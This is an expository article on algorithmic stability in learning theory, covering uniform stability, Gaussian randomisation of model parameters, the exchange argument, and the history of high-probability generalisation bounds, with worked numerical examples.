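# Algorithmic stability and Gaussian randomisation of outputs as routes to generalisation bounds

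## The generalisation gap, stability and randomised outputs

Algorithmic stability measures how little the output of a machine learning procedure changes when a small part of its training data changes. Learning theorists study it because it limits how far a model's errors on new data can exceed its errors on its training data. An inequality that states such a limit is called a generalisation bound. The first bounds based on stability date from the 1970s. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced uniform stability, the version behind most of the bounds in use today. When a procedure is not stable enough for a bound to apply, one remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the parameters of the model it returns. The noise makes the results from similar training sets harder to tell apart, but it usually reduces accuracy.

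### Training error, expected error and the gap between them

A sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ) consists of n training examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Each example might be a patient's blood results and diagnosis. A learning algorithm A maps every possible sample S to a parameter vector A(S), a list of numbers that determines a model, such as the weights of a neural network. A loss function ℓ(w, z) measures how badly the model with parameters w does on the example z, on a scale from 0 to L. The simplest loss for classification is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so L = 1.

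Two averages of the loss matter:

R_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, zᵢ), the training error

R(w) = E ℓ(w, Z), the expected error on a new example Z

The generalisation gap is R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)), the expected error minus the training error. We can compute the training error from the sample, but the expected error depends on an unknown distribution. A bound on the gap therefore lets us use the training error to bound the expected error. Kutin and Niyogi (2013) point out in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* that a small gap does not make a model good. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same useless model has a gap of zero on average.

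For parameters w fixed before seeing the data, the n losses are independent and each has mean R(w), so the training error is an unbiased estimate of R(w). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, shows that R(w) − R_S(w) is at most L√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This argument fails for A(S) because the same examples both select the model and evaluate it, as *Algorithmic Stability I* explains (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026). For example, if 1,000 models guess the yes-or-no labels of ten training examples by coin flip, each model has an expected error of one half and gets all ten labels right with probability 1/1,024. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 makes no training error is about 62%, and an algorithm that minimises training error will then return such a model.

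The older way to handle the selection is to count the models. If the algorithm chooses among N models, Hoeffding's inequality applied to each shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all N gaps are at most L√(ln(N/δ)/(2n)) simultaneously. For the coin-flippers with δ = 0.05 this bound is 0.70, which covers the true gap of 0.5. Such bounds are called uniform convergence bounds, and for infinite families a measure of richness such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces ln N. Their weakness is that they also cover models the algorithm would never return. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, restate the known result that for convex learning problems with d parameters, uniform convergence cannot in general give a rate better than order √(d/n), which is useless when d exceeds n. A stability bound concerns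 only the model that the algorithm returns and depends on how that model responds to a change in the data, so it can succeed where the family is too rich for uniform convergence. For example, the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a point by a vote among the closest training examples, chooses from a family of infinite VC dimension, yet each example affects only the predictions near it. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, identify a drawback of stability, which is that the usual definitions cover every possible value of the data, however unlikely.

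### Stability of the loss and sensitivity of the parameters

Neighbouring samples are two training sets S and S′ of equal size that differ in one example. The uniform stability of an algorithm is

γ = sup |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)|,

where the supremum runs over all neighbouring samples and all test points z. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that z has nothing to do with S or S′. The definition thus takes the worst sample, the worst replacement and the worst test point together. The data distribution does not enter, so a mathematician can establish γ for an algorithm without knowing where the data will come from. That is also what makes the condition hard to meet, and weaker forms of stability put averages in place of some of the worst cases.

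The definition above replaces an example, whereas Bousquet and Elisseeff remove one and write β for the resulting stability constant. Replacing an example amounts to removing the old one and adding the new one, so stability β under removal gives γ ≤ 2β, which accounts for some of the extra factors of two in the literature. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses the removal form.

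Parameter sensitivity leaves the loss out and measures how far the parameter vector itself moves:

c_A = sup ‖A(S) − A(S′)‖,

again over all neighbouring samples, with the ordinary Euclidean distance. The notation is that of Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*. Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, write β_n for the same quantity and call it hypothesis sensitivity. They propose "loss stability" as a more informative name for what Bousquet and Elisseeff measured. Bassily and colleagues use the term uniform argument stability.

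The mean of n numbers in [0, 1] illustrates both quantities. Let A(S) = (z₁ + … + zₙ)/n. Replacing zᵢ by zᵢ′ moves the mean by |zᵢ − zᵢ′|/n. This is at most 1/n, with equality when a 0 is replaced by a 1, so c_A = 1/n. Suppose we use the mean to predict the next number, with the squared error (w − z)² as the loss. On [0, 1] this loss changes at most twice as fast as w, so γ ≤ 2/n. If the numbers have variance v, the mean's expected squared error is v + v/n on a new number and v − v/n on the training numbers, so the average gap is exactly 2v/n. Since v cannot exceed 1/4, the average gap is at most 1/(2n), well below γ, which bounds the average gap of every uniformly stable algorithm.

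The step from c_A to γ in this example works for any Lipschitz loss. A loss is G-Lipschitz in the parameters if |ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w′, z)| ≤ G‖w − w′‖ for all w, w′ and z, that is, if it changes at most in proportion to the parameters, with factor G. Put A(S) and A(S′) in place of w and w′, and the result is

γ ≤ G c_A.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this as the template of most stability proofs, which first show that neighbouring samples give nearby outputs and then apply the Lipschitz property. However, a small γ does not imply a small c_A. Reordering the hidden units of a neural network, together with their connections, can move the parameter vector a long way without changing any prediction. An algorithm may therefore have a small γ and a large c_A, in which case theorems that assume a small c_A do not help.

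This step fails for the 0-1 loss, which is not Lipschitz. Suppose the mean of 100 numbers serves as a cut-off, with every number above it labelled "high". Replacing one number can move the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.51. A test point at 0.505 then changes from "high" to "low", and its loss changes by 1. So γ = 1 although c_A = 1/100, and a larger sample does not help, because some test point always lies between the two cut-offs. Bousquet and Elisseeff observed that uniform stability under the 0-1 loss can only be 0 or 1. Kutin and Niyogi noted the consequence that a classifier that outputs plain labels and has uniform stability below 1 must return the same function for every training set.

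Bousquet and Elisseeff get around this by using the real-valued score f(x), whose sign gives the label. For a true label y of +1 or −1, their substitute loss is 1 when y·f(x) ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at y·f(x) = m, and stays at 0 beyond. This loss is Lipschitz in the score with factor 1/m and never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so a bound on its expected value also bounds the error rate. A larger margin m improves stability but gives more correct predictions a nonzero loss. As this example shows, γ depends on both the algorithm and the loss. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) makes this point when contrasting uniform stability with differential privacy, a condition on the output distribution that does not depend on a loss.

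### Randomised algorithms and the two kinds of guarantee

Many algorithms use chance, for instance in the starting weights of a neural network. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, treat such an algorithm as a function of the sample and an independent random seed. They extend uniform stability by requiring that, for every test point, the loss averaged over seeds changes by at most a fixed amount. The loss under a particular seed may still change a great deal.

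Maurer's description is equivalent for most purposes and more convenient for what follows. A randomised algorithm maps each sample S to a probability distribution Q_S over parameter vectors. In Gaussian randomisation, Q_S is the normal distribution with mean A(S) and covariance σ²I. In practice, one runs the original algorithm to obtain A(S), then adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate.

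Rivasplata and colleagues consider a classifier that draws fresh noisy parameters from Q_S for every prediction. A bound on its mean loss is an averaged bound, and its failure probability δ is over the sample alone. Maurer concentrates on the case where a single draw w is kept for all predictions. A single-draw bound limits R(w) − R_S(w) for that w, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw. The single-draw case is closer to ordinary practice, in which people deploy one model, and Maurer remarks that the averaged problem is often easier.

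A bound on the mean error over draws of the noise can be much smaller than a bound that holds for a single draw. Suppose that on some sample 2% of the draws give a model that is always wrong on new data, while the rest give a perfect one. The mean error is 0.02, but a bound that holds for a single draw with 99% confidence must be at least 1. Markov's inequality converts a mean error of ε into a single-draw bound, since at most a fraction δ of the draws can have an error above ε/δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01 this bound is 2, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. Good single-draw bounds depend on ln(1/δ) instead of 1/δ and need a separate proof. Both kinds of bound apply to parameters with noise added rather than directly to A(S), and the unperturbed model may do better or worse.

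### Distances between distributions

Once the output is a distribution, stability means that Q_S and Q_S′ are close for neighbouring samples. Two measures of closeness recur. One is the total variation distance TV(P, Q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is symmetric and lies between 0 and 1. If a loss takes values in [0, L], its means under P and Q differ by at most L·TV(P, Q), so a small total variation distance between Q_S and Q_S′ gives uniform stability of the mean loss, even for the 0-1 loss.

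The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the mean log-ratio of the two densities p and q,

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ln(p(w)/q(w))].

The KL divergence is never negative, but it is not a true distance, since exchanging P and Q can change its value (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). It is defined as infinite when P gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under Q (*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, 2018). Pinsker's inequality, TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2), bounds the total variation distance in terms of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is also the central term of PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the loss of a randomised predictor in terms of its divergence from a distribution fixed before anyone sees the data.

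For two Gaussians with means a and b and the same covariance σ²I, the calculation is short. The log-ratio of the densities at w is (‖w − b‖² − ‖w − a‖²)/(2σ²). For w from the first Gaussian in d dimensions, ‖w − b‖² has mean ‖a − b‖² + dσ² and ‖w − a‖² has mean dσ². The terms with d cancel, and

KL = ‖a − b‖²/(2σ²).

The KL divergence between the two Gaussians depends only on the distance between their means in units of σ, however many parameters there are. At a distance of one σ, the divergence is 0.5 and Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by 0.5, while the true value is about 0.38. Without noise, two distinct vectors A(S) and A(S′) have total variation distance 1 and infinite KL divergence however close they are, so a deterministic algorithm with a small c_A needs noise before these measures can reflect its stability.

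### What proofs, constructions and computed bounds can establish

A theorem that proves an upper bound covers every algorithm, loss and distribution that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried, but gives no information about other cases. A bound in terms of γ is also conditional until someone proves a value of γ for the specific algorithm. Such stability proofs are separate work and have their own assumptions, such as convexity.

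An upper bound may also be looser than necessary, and a worst-case construction can settle whether it is. In *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, Dewasurendra (2026) constructs, for every n, γ and L, a regression problem whose generalisation gap is as large as the best known upper bound allows, up to a constant factor. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give both an upper bound and a construction that matches it. Once a construction matches the upper bound, improving the rate requires stronger assumptions. Such a construction does not show that the gap is nearly as large for the algorithms and data that people use.

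Computing a bound's value shows whether it is vacuous, meaning no better than what is known without it, such as that an error rate is at most 1. Rivasplata and colleagues restate Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for the support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. Under their normalisation, the bound adds 2/(λn) + (1 + 4/λ)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the training error, which they measure with a substitute loss like the one above. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added amount is about 0.06 for λ = 1, small enough to be informative, but about 4.9 for λ = 0.01, which makes the bound vacuous. Results that hold only up to an unspecified constant, like the matching rates above, cannot be checked this way. Rivasplata and colleagues described their 2018 bound as apparently the first stability-based one to give non-trivial values, sixteen years after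 uniform stability first appeared in the literature.

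## Proofs that stability bounds the average gap, and the forms of stability they need

### The exchange argument

The generalisation gap of a uniformly stable algorithm, averaged over all samples, is at most γ. The proof is short and compares the loss on a training example with the loss on a fresh example that replaces it. Let z₁′, …, zₙ′ be n further independent draws from the distribution that produced the sample S, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by zᵢ′. All expectations below are over both S and the new draws.

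By the definition of the training error,

E R_S(A(S)) = (1/n) Σᵢ E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ).

Now exchange zᵢ and zᵢ′. The sample S becomes S⁽ⁱ⁾ and the test point zᵢ becomes zᵢ′. Because the two examples are independent draws from one distribution, the exchange leaves the joint distribution of all the draws as it was, and so

E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) = E ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′).

The example zᵢ′ played no part in the training of A(S), so the loss of A(S) on it has the expected error as its mean:

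E R(A(S)) = E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ′).

Averaging over i and subtracting gives

E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′)].

On the right, S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ are neighbouring samples and both losses are evaluated at the same test point, so each difference lies between −γ and γ. The mean gap therefore lies in the same range.

Every step before the last is an equality. For example, when the algorithm outputs the mean of n numbers and the loss is squared error, replacing zᵢ by zᵢ′ pulls the mean slightly towards zᵢ′. This lowers the squared error at zᵢ′ by 2v/n on average, where v is the variance of the numbers, and 2v/n is exactly the algorithm's average gap. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the identity for a single position i, assuming that the algorithm ignores the order of its examples. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) averages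 over all n positions, which makes that assumption unnecessary.

Only the exchange step needs independent, identically distributed data. Suppose a fault in data collection records a single draw z and copies it n times. The mean of the copies is z, its training error is 0, and its expected squared error on a new number is 2v. With v = 1/4, the gap is 0.5. Uniform stability does not depend on the distribution, so with n = 100, γ ≤ 2/n = 0.02 still holds, but the bound on the gap fails.

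The mean gap can also be small when the gaps on individual samples are large, because positive and negative gaps can cancel. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen say this is why bounds for a single sample need more than the exchange argument. Less cancellation is possible when the algorithm minimises the training error. The learned model's training error is then never above that of the best fixed model, whose training error is close to its expected error, so the gap is unlikely to be far below zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deduce that for such algorithms the mean absolute gap exceeds the absolute value of the mean gap by at most 2L/√n.

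### Weaker forms of stability

The exchange argument needs less than uniform stability, and the earliest results on stability used averages instead of worst cases. According to Bousquet and Elisseeff, Rogers and Wagner showed in 1978 that the average effect of removing one training example limits the variance of the leave-one-out error, which is the average, over all training examples, of the loss on each one when the algorithm is trained on the rest. Rogers and Wagner applied the result to the k-nearest-neighbour rule, and Devroye and Wagner extended the approach in 1979 to other rules that classify a point from its neighbours. Twenty years later, Kearns and Ron named the underlying property hypothesis stability. They also proved that algorithms which search a family of finite VC dimension are stable in a related sense, so stability analysis gives bounds no worse than those from VC dimension.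 Bousquet and Elisseeff then introduced the worst-case version to obtain better confidence terms.

Elisseeff and colleagues show why the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1 has hypothesis stability. Each training example determines the label in the region of points closest to it. The n regions together have probability 1, so by symmetry each has mean probability 1/n. Removing an example changes predictions only in its region, so the loss at a fresh test point changes with probability at most 1/n.

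However, this property does not control the generalisation gap. Suppose the labels are coin flips and no two inputs coincide. The rule reproduces every training label, because each training input is its own nearest neighbour, but it is wrong on half of all new examples, so the gap is 0.5 for every n. The leave-one-out error is close to 0.5 and so estimates the expected error correctly. Error stability, a still weaker condition of Kearns and Ron, requires that the expected error change little when one example changes. It does not control the gap either, because the expected error here is one half for every sample. Kutin and Niyogi make the same point about error stability with a similar rule, which uses training labels only very close to the training points.

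A condition that bounds the gap must therefore involve the loss at the exchanged example itself. The table gives the main forms, where Dᵢ(z) = ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z) is the change in loss at z. The last column is for losses in [0, L] and a deterministic algorithm. The column before it extends the definitions to algorithms that use a random seed.

| Form of stability | Quantity that must be small | Sample | Test point | Random seed | Guarantee |
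|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | γ = sup \|Dᵢ(z)\| | worst case | worst case | mean loss over seeds, then the change | mean gap at most γ; single-sample bounds in ln(1/δ) |
| Uniform replace-one | sup (1/n) Σᵢ \|Dᵢ(z)\| | worst case, but averaged over the position i | worst case | mean loss over seeds, then the change | mean gap at most this quantity |
| Mean-square (L2) | γ₂ = √(E Dᵢ(z)²) | mean | mean | mean of squared changes, same seed on both samples | mean absolute gap at most 3γ₂ + 2L/√n |
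| Hypothesis | E \|Dᵢ(z)\| | mean | mean over a fresh example | mean of absolute changes, same seed | leave-one-out error, with a term in 1/δ |
| Pointwise hypothesis | h = E \|Dᵢ(zᵢ)\| | mean | the training example that leaves the sample | mean of absolute changes, same seed | mean squared gap at most L²/(2n) + 3Lh |
| On-average replace-one | \|(1/n) Σᵢ E Dᵢ(zᵢ′)\| | mean | the example that enters the sample | mean | equal to the absolute value of the mean gap |

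Uniform stability implies all the other forms. On-average replace-one stability is the weakest condition that bounds the mean gap, because the exchange identity makes it equivalent to a small mean gap. The forms between these two cannot all be ranked from strongest to weakest. An algorithm that uses only its first √n examples is stable in the uniform replace-one sense, because replacing any later example has no effect and the change averaged over positions is at most L/√n. It need not be uniformly stable, because replacing its first example can change the loss by L.

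Bousquet and Elisseeff originally defined pointwise hypothesis stability by removing the example zᵢ, but this definition does not support their proof. The proof treats replacing an example as removing it and then adding another. It evaluates the effect of the addition at zᵢ, which is in neither training set at that step, and the pointwise condition does not cover such a point. After Poggio and co-workers noticed the mistake, Elisseeff and colleagues corrected the definition in 2005 by comparing two samples of equal size, as in the table.

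Mean-square stability goes back to Kale and co-workers in 2011. Yuan and Li (2022) proved the guarantee in the table in *Boosting the Confidence of Generalization for L2-Stable Randomized Learning Algorithms*. Their definition averages over a test point Z, and the guarantee holds only if the condition covers the replaced training example as well as a fresh point. If it covered only a fresh point, the nearest-neighbour rule on coin-flip labels would have γ₂ ≤ √(2/n). For n = 10,000, the bound on its mean absolute gap would then be about 0.06, while the true gap is 0.5.

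With that reading, the result of Yuan and Li improves on the older one when every replacement has a small effect. If L = 1, n = 10,000 and the loss changes by 0.01 at each replacement, their bound on the mean absolute gap is 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. The bound on the mean squared gap for pointwise hypothesis stability gives √(0.00005 + 0.03), or about 0.17. The advantage disappears for the 0-1 loss because the change is then always 0 or 1, so its mean square equals its mean and γ₂ is the square root of the corresponding hypothesis stability.

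### Why averages give 1/δ

A user has one sample and wants a bound that fails with probability at most δ. If we know only that the mean squared gap is at most V, then by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of an absolute gap of t or more is at most V/t². Setting this equal to δ gives t = √(V/δ). If we have a bound on the mean absolute gap, Markov's inequality gives a factor of 1/δ instead of √(1/δ). Uniform stability permits a stronger argument because it limits the effect of replacing any one example in every possible sample. Concentration inequalities for such quantities give failure probabilities that decrease exponentially, so the resulting bounds have terms in ln(1/δ).

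The difference is modest at ordinary confidence levels and very large at high ones. For n = 10,000, L = 1 and pointwise hypothesis stability h = 1/n, the Chebyshev bound on the gap is 0.084 at δ = 0.05. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for uniform stability γ = 1/n is 0.037. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the Chebyshev bound is 18.7, which is vacuous, while the uniform stability bound is 0.079. Comparing several algorithms can require a very small δ. Elisseeff and colleagues point out that someone who compares Q algorithms on one sample needs all Q bounds to hold together, which means using δ/Q for each. With 100 algorithms, a term in 1/√δ becomes ten times larger.

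A construction by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows that the 1/δ cannot be removed in general. Each example in their learning problem records a coin flip, which determines which of two acceptable models has a loss of +1 and which has a loss of −1. There are also many bad models, which fit particular samples but have an expected loss of 1. Usually the coin flips in the sample do not balance, and one of the acceptable models has the lowest training error. When they balance exactly, both acceptable models have training error 0, and one of the bad models almost always has a training error slightly below 0. Any algorithm that minimises training error then returns a bad model. The probability of this is about 7% for 100 examples and about 0.8% for 10,000. The algorithm is on-average replace-one stable at a rate of order 1/√n, but its probability of returning a bad model falls no faster than that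 rate, whereas a bound in ln(1/δ) would require it to fall exponentially.

One of the two ways round the obstacle is to allow exceptions but make them extremely rare. Kutin and Niyogi require that, for all but an exponentially small fraction of draws, replacing an example changes the loss at the new example and the average loss on the n − 1 shared examples by at most λ/n each. They call this training stability and use it to prove exponential bounds. Their constants are large. With λ = L = 1, limiting the gap to 0.1 at δ = 0.05 takes about 2.5 million examples, even where the theorem's other conditions hold.

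The other is to change the algorithm. Yuan and Li use Schapire's confidence-boosting method. They divide the sample into K equal parts, train one model on each, and keep the model whose training error on its own part is closest to its error on the rest of the data. Each run has a fixed chance of a small gap, so the probability that all K runs fail decreases exponentially in K, and a K of order ln(1/δ) suffices. With one natural choice of constants and δ = 0.01, this means twelve parts, so each model is trained on a twelfth of the data. The selection also favours a small gap over a low error, so it could pick a uniformly poor model over a good one. Yuan and Li change the selection rule to bound the error itself.

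### When learning requires stability

The exchange identity also implies a converse, that an algorithm with a small mean gap must be on-average replace-one stable. This does not imply that learning requires stability, because an algorithm may find good models without having a small gap.

Kutin and Niyogi answered this for noise-free classification, in which some model in the family labels every example correctly. An algorithm that minimises training error then always reaches a training error of 0, so its gap equals its expected error. A model trained on a sample that includes a new example u will label u correctly, so its loss at u equals that of the model trained without u exactly when the second model also labels u correctly. The algorithm is therefore stable at u for all but an exponentially small fraction of draws if and only if its expected error decreases exponentially with n. Such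 stability holds at a common rate for every input distribution and every target in the family exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The equivalence is strict, but stability in this setting is nearly a restatement of low error.

Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002) studied training-error minimisation more generally and connected its success with well-posedness, the requirement that small changes in the data change the solution only slightly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that the argument for necessity relies on the equivalence of learnability and uniform convergence. That equivalence is a theorem for standard classification and regression, so in those settings the argument adds a second characterisation to one already known.

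Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then showed that the equivalence fails for more general losses. In their example, a model is a vector w of length at most 1, and a training example consists of a point x and a mask of zeros and ones. The loss is the distance from w to x, counting only the coordinates where the mask is 1. Suppose x is always the origin and each mask value is an independent fair coin flip. The best model is w = 0, with an expected loss of 0. With ten training examples and more than 1,024 coordinates, the probability is above 63% that some coordinate has a mask value of 0 in all ten. The unit vector along that coordinate has a training error of 0 and an expected loss of 1/2. In infinitely many dimensions, such a coordinate exists almost surely for every sample size, so uniform convergence fails however much data there is. With a small extra term in the loss, the only minimiser of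 the training error has an expected loss of at least 1/2, while the best possible expected loss is at most 0.01.

The problem is still learnable. Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training error makes the minimiser uniformly stable, with γ of order 1/(λn), and if λ shrinks slowly enough as n grows, the expected error approaches the best possible. This does not rely on uniform convergence, which fails even with the penalty included in the loss, because the unit vector along the unseen coordinate still has a gap of 1/2.

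A problem is learnable if some algorithm has a mean expected error that approaches the best possible at a rate valid for all distributions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a general theorem that any problem with a bounded loss is learnable if and only if some algorithm is stable in the uniform replace-one sense and has a mean training error that approaches the minimum, again for all distributions.

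Stability suffices for learning when the algorithm minimises training error. Such an algorithm does at least as well on the sample as the best fixed model w*, so its mean training error is at most R(w*). Its mean expected error exceeds its mean training error by the mean gap, which stability bounds. The converse starts with any algorithm that learns and gives it only the first √n examples. As above, this makes it stable at rate L/√n, and it still learns because √n also grows without limit. The rest of the proof shows that the modified algorithm comes close to minimising the training error on the whole sample.

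This construction shows whether a problem is learnable but is of little use for rates, because with 10,000 examples the modified algorithm uses only 100. The theorem also guarantees only that *some* stable algorithm exists. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example of another algorithm that learns without any stability. Its models are finite sets of numbers between 0 and 1, with a loss of 1 on numbers in the set and 0 on all others. Given a sample without repeated values, it returns the sample itself. For a continuous distribution, the training error is then 1 and the expected error is 0, so the algorithm finds a perfect model with a gap of −1. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left open whether any well-known application of machine learning is learnable without uniform convergence.

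### Stability for each seed and stability on average

The characterisation becomes stronger if the algorithm trains on a random subset of √n examples instead of the first √n. A replaced example is in the subset with probability about 1/√n, and if it is not, the output does not change. The loss at any test point, averaged over subsets, therefore changes by at most about L/√n for every sample and every replacement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thus obtain, for every learnable problem, a randomised algorithm whose mean loss is uniformly stable.

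With n = 10,000, however, a given example falls into 1% of the subsets, and for those subsets replacing it may change the loss by the full L. So the algorithm is stable on average over seeds but not for every seed, and average stability supports different guarantees from stability for every seed.

Stability for each seed is the simpler case, because fixing a seed that is independent of the data gives an ordinary deterministic algorithm. The usual bounds then hold for the model that a single run produces. Yuan and Li note that it is enough for uniform stability to hold for all but a fraction δ′ of seeds, if δ′ is added to the failure probability. If only the mean loss is uniformly stable, the same reasoning gives only an averaged bound.

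Elisseeff and colleagues gave two ways to bound the gap for a single run. The first extends pointwise hypothesis stability by using the same seed on both samples and averaging the absolute change in loss over seeds as well as samples. Using a new seed for the second sample would also count changes caused by the seed. If the average is at most h for every position, then with probability at least 1 − δ over sample and seed, the gap is at most √((2L² + 12Lnh)/(nδ)). This bound has the usual weakness of growing as 1/√δ when δ shrinks.

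The second route starts from uniform stability of the mean loss and adds a condition on the seed. Suppose the seed consists of T independent parts, and changing one of them changes the loss by at most ρ. Then the loss of a single run stays close to its mean over seeds, and the bound for one run has a term √(2T)·ρ·√ln(2/δ) in addition to the terms for the data. When a predictor averages T models trained on separate random subsets, ρ is of order 1/T and the extra term is of order 1/√T. The condition can fail for other algorithms. Yuan and Li observe that ρ can remain of order 1 for stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses with step sizes proportional to 1/t, which makes the bound vacuous.

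Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen use a condition between the two extremes. It takes the worst case over samples and test points but averages the squared change over seeds, again with the same seed on both samples. Under this condition, they bound the root mean square of the gap over seeds, with high probability over the draw of the sample and without altering the algorithm. Using Chebyshev's inequality to bound the gap for a single run brings back a factor of 1/√δ, this time for the draw of the seed.

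In Gaussian randomisation the seed is the noise vector. Adding the same noise to A(S) and A(S′) does not change the distance between them, so the 0-1 loss can still change by 1 and stability for each seed fails. But the loss averaged over the noise changes by at most L·c_A/(2σ), by Pinsker's inequality. For the cut-off at the mean of 100 numbers, where c_A = 0.01, noise with σ = 0.1 reduces the uniform stability of the 0-1 loss, averaged over the noise, from 1 to at most 0.05.

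## High-probability bounds and the constructions that match them

### From the mean gap to one training run

A bound on the mean gap reveals little about the gap on one sample, since positive and negative gaps can cancel. If the gap is 0.27 on one sample in ten and −0.03 on the others, the mean gap is 0, yet one user in ten gets a model whose expected error is 0.27 above its training error. Markov's inequality does not help, because it applies only to nonnegative quantities. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, make this point and add that high confidence matters most when people act on the training error, for example by training with many settings and keeping the best result, or by stopping training once the error passes a threshold.

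High-probability bounds for uniformly stable algorithms have a stability term, which contains γ, and a sampling term of order L√(ln(1/δ)/n). An algorithm that ignores its data has γ = 0, but its training error still differs from its expected error by about the sampling term. No analysis can therefore remove that term without further assumptions, and improvements since 2002 have mostly been to the stability term.

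### The stability term from 2002 to 2026

Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound of 2002 rests on McDiarmid's inequality. If replacing any one of n independent inputs changes a quantity by at most c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the quantity exceeds its mean by at most c√(n ln(1/δ)/2). Replacing one training example changes the expected error by at most γ. In the training error, the losses on the n − 1 shared examples change by at most γ each, and the replaced example contributes at most L/n. The gap therefore changes by at most 2γ + L/n. Its mean is at most γ by the exchange argument, so with probability at least 1 − δ

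R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)) ≤ γ + (2γ + L/n)√(n ln(1/δ)/2).

The stability term is of order γ√(n ln(1/δ)), which is √n times larger than the bound on the mean. The extra factor doesn't matter when γ is of order 1/n, but it makes the bound vacuous once γ reaches L/√n.

Useful algorithms often have a γ of that size. For convex losses with values in [0, 1] and Lipschitz factor 1 on the unit ball, the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² described earlier gives a γ of order 1/(λn) but can raise the error by order λ. The mean error is best balanced at λ = 1/√n, which makes γ of order 1/√n too. A high-probability guarantee from the 2002 bound requires a larger λ. The sum λ + 1/(λ√n) is smallest at λ = n^(−1/4), so the guaranteed distance from the best possible error shrinks only as n^(−1/4) rather than 1/√n. For n = 10,000 and constants of 1, this is about 0.1 instead of 0.01.

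Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, reduced the stability term to √(γL ln(1/δ)). For the proof only, they consider many runs of the algorithm on independent samples and pick a run with nearly the largest gap, using a randomised selection rule from differential privacy. Replacing one example hardly affects the selection, so the whole procedure is stable and the selected run has a small mean gap. If the largest of many gaps is small on average, a single gap is rarely large. For the penalised problem above, the new bound improves the guarantee to order n^(−1/3).

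In 2019 Feldman and Vondrák derived the same term more briefly. They divide the sample into blocks of m examples and fix everything outside one block. McDiarmid's inequality then bounds the gap on that block by a term of order γ√m + L/√m, and the gap on the whole sample is the average over blocks. Setting m = L/γ makes the sum 2√(γL). With γ = 0.01 and L = 1, each block has 100 examples.

The same paper improves on this by also shrinking the range of the loss. It subtracts the mean loss and clamps the result to a narrower range, which introduces only a small error because the algorithm is stable. Repeating the two steps at about log n levels gives a stability term of γ ln n ln(n/δ). An algorithm with γ of order 1/√n then has nearly the same guarantee as one that ignores its data. For the penalised problem the rate becomes ln(n/δ)/√n, confirming a conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

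In *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) shortened the proof, reduced the term to γ ln n ln(1/δ), and asked whether the remaining ln n was necessary. In *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (August 2026) proved that it is not and reduced the term to γ ln(1/δ).

### The reduction to weakly interacting functions

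Both of these last results use a reduction due to Bousquet and colleagues. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ again be the sample with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example zᵢ′, and define

gᵢ = E[R(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ)],

where the mean is over zᵢ′ alone. Thus gᵢ compares the expected error of a model trained without zᵢ with its loss on zᵢ. Putting zᵢ back changes each of the two quantities by at most γ, so the gap differs from the average of the gᵢ by at most 2γ.

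Each function gᵢ has mean zero over zᵢ when the other examples are fixed, because zᵢ is a fresh test point for a model trained without it. Given zᵢ alone, the mean of gᵢ lies between −L and L. Replacing any other example zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2γ.

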